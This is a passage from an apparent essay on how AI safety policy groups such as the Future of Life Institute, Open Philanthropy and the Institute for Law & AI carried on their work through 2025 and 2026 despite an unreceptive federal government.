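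Timelines did not lengthen to match. Berger reported that AI systems were making new tests obsolete soon after researchers released them, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had said their models were close to being able to help someone design a biological weapon. So for a year or more, people in the field had short timelines and faced an unfriendly federal government, nearly the reverse of the situation of an organization with long timelines and a White House that wanted its advice.

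Most of the policy work continued. Open Philanthropy kept funding national policy, international coordination and the training of policy staff. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to a less receptive government by asking for more than it had in 2023. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. The Institute for Law & AI planned in 2026 to expand its fellowships and to study policies that keep options open while the future of AI remains uncertain (LawAI, 2026).

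The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, although its staff and many of its potential donors thought the danger was near. Only two of the 45 organizations in the field growth analysis were founded in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the analyst compiled the list in September 2025 and new groups are easy to miss, but a drop is what one would expect if founders respond to politics.

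Some of the work also changed form. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who works at a British think tank on extreme risks, recommended that her colleagues make better arguments to officials and the public, look for proposals that reduce AI risk and truly serve other political aims, and write regulations now for when interest returns. She thought an incident or a startling new capability might revive that interest, and that governments would then want plans that were ready to use. Hardly anyone in the field made such preparations in 2016.

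FLI found common aims with one interested government, Florida's. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on the harm that AI companion apps might do to families. They were to produce a training course for crisis counselors and a form for residents to report harms. This work has little to do with superintelligence, but it gave FLI a working relationship with a Republican state government.

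The persistence of policy work after 2024 counts against the view that a political opening explains everything. But it may not support the timelines explanation, because an organization with trained staff and several years of funding will usually carry on for a while whatever its members believe. FLI's tougher demands are better evidence for that explanation than its continued existence. The most informative case would be a period when people came to think advanced AI was further off while politicians stayed interested, but there has been no such period since 2015.

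By the autumn of 2026 the test was also weaker, because some political interest had returned. In September FLI welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations to rein in the race to superintelligence, though it wanted practical measures to follow. It also held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, which its October newsletter described under the headline "What do Bernie and Bannon agree on?", a reference to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Policy work in 2025 therefore shows more clearly what organizations did when the federal government did not want to hear from them, since by late 2026 they could again expect some politicians to listen.
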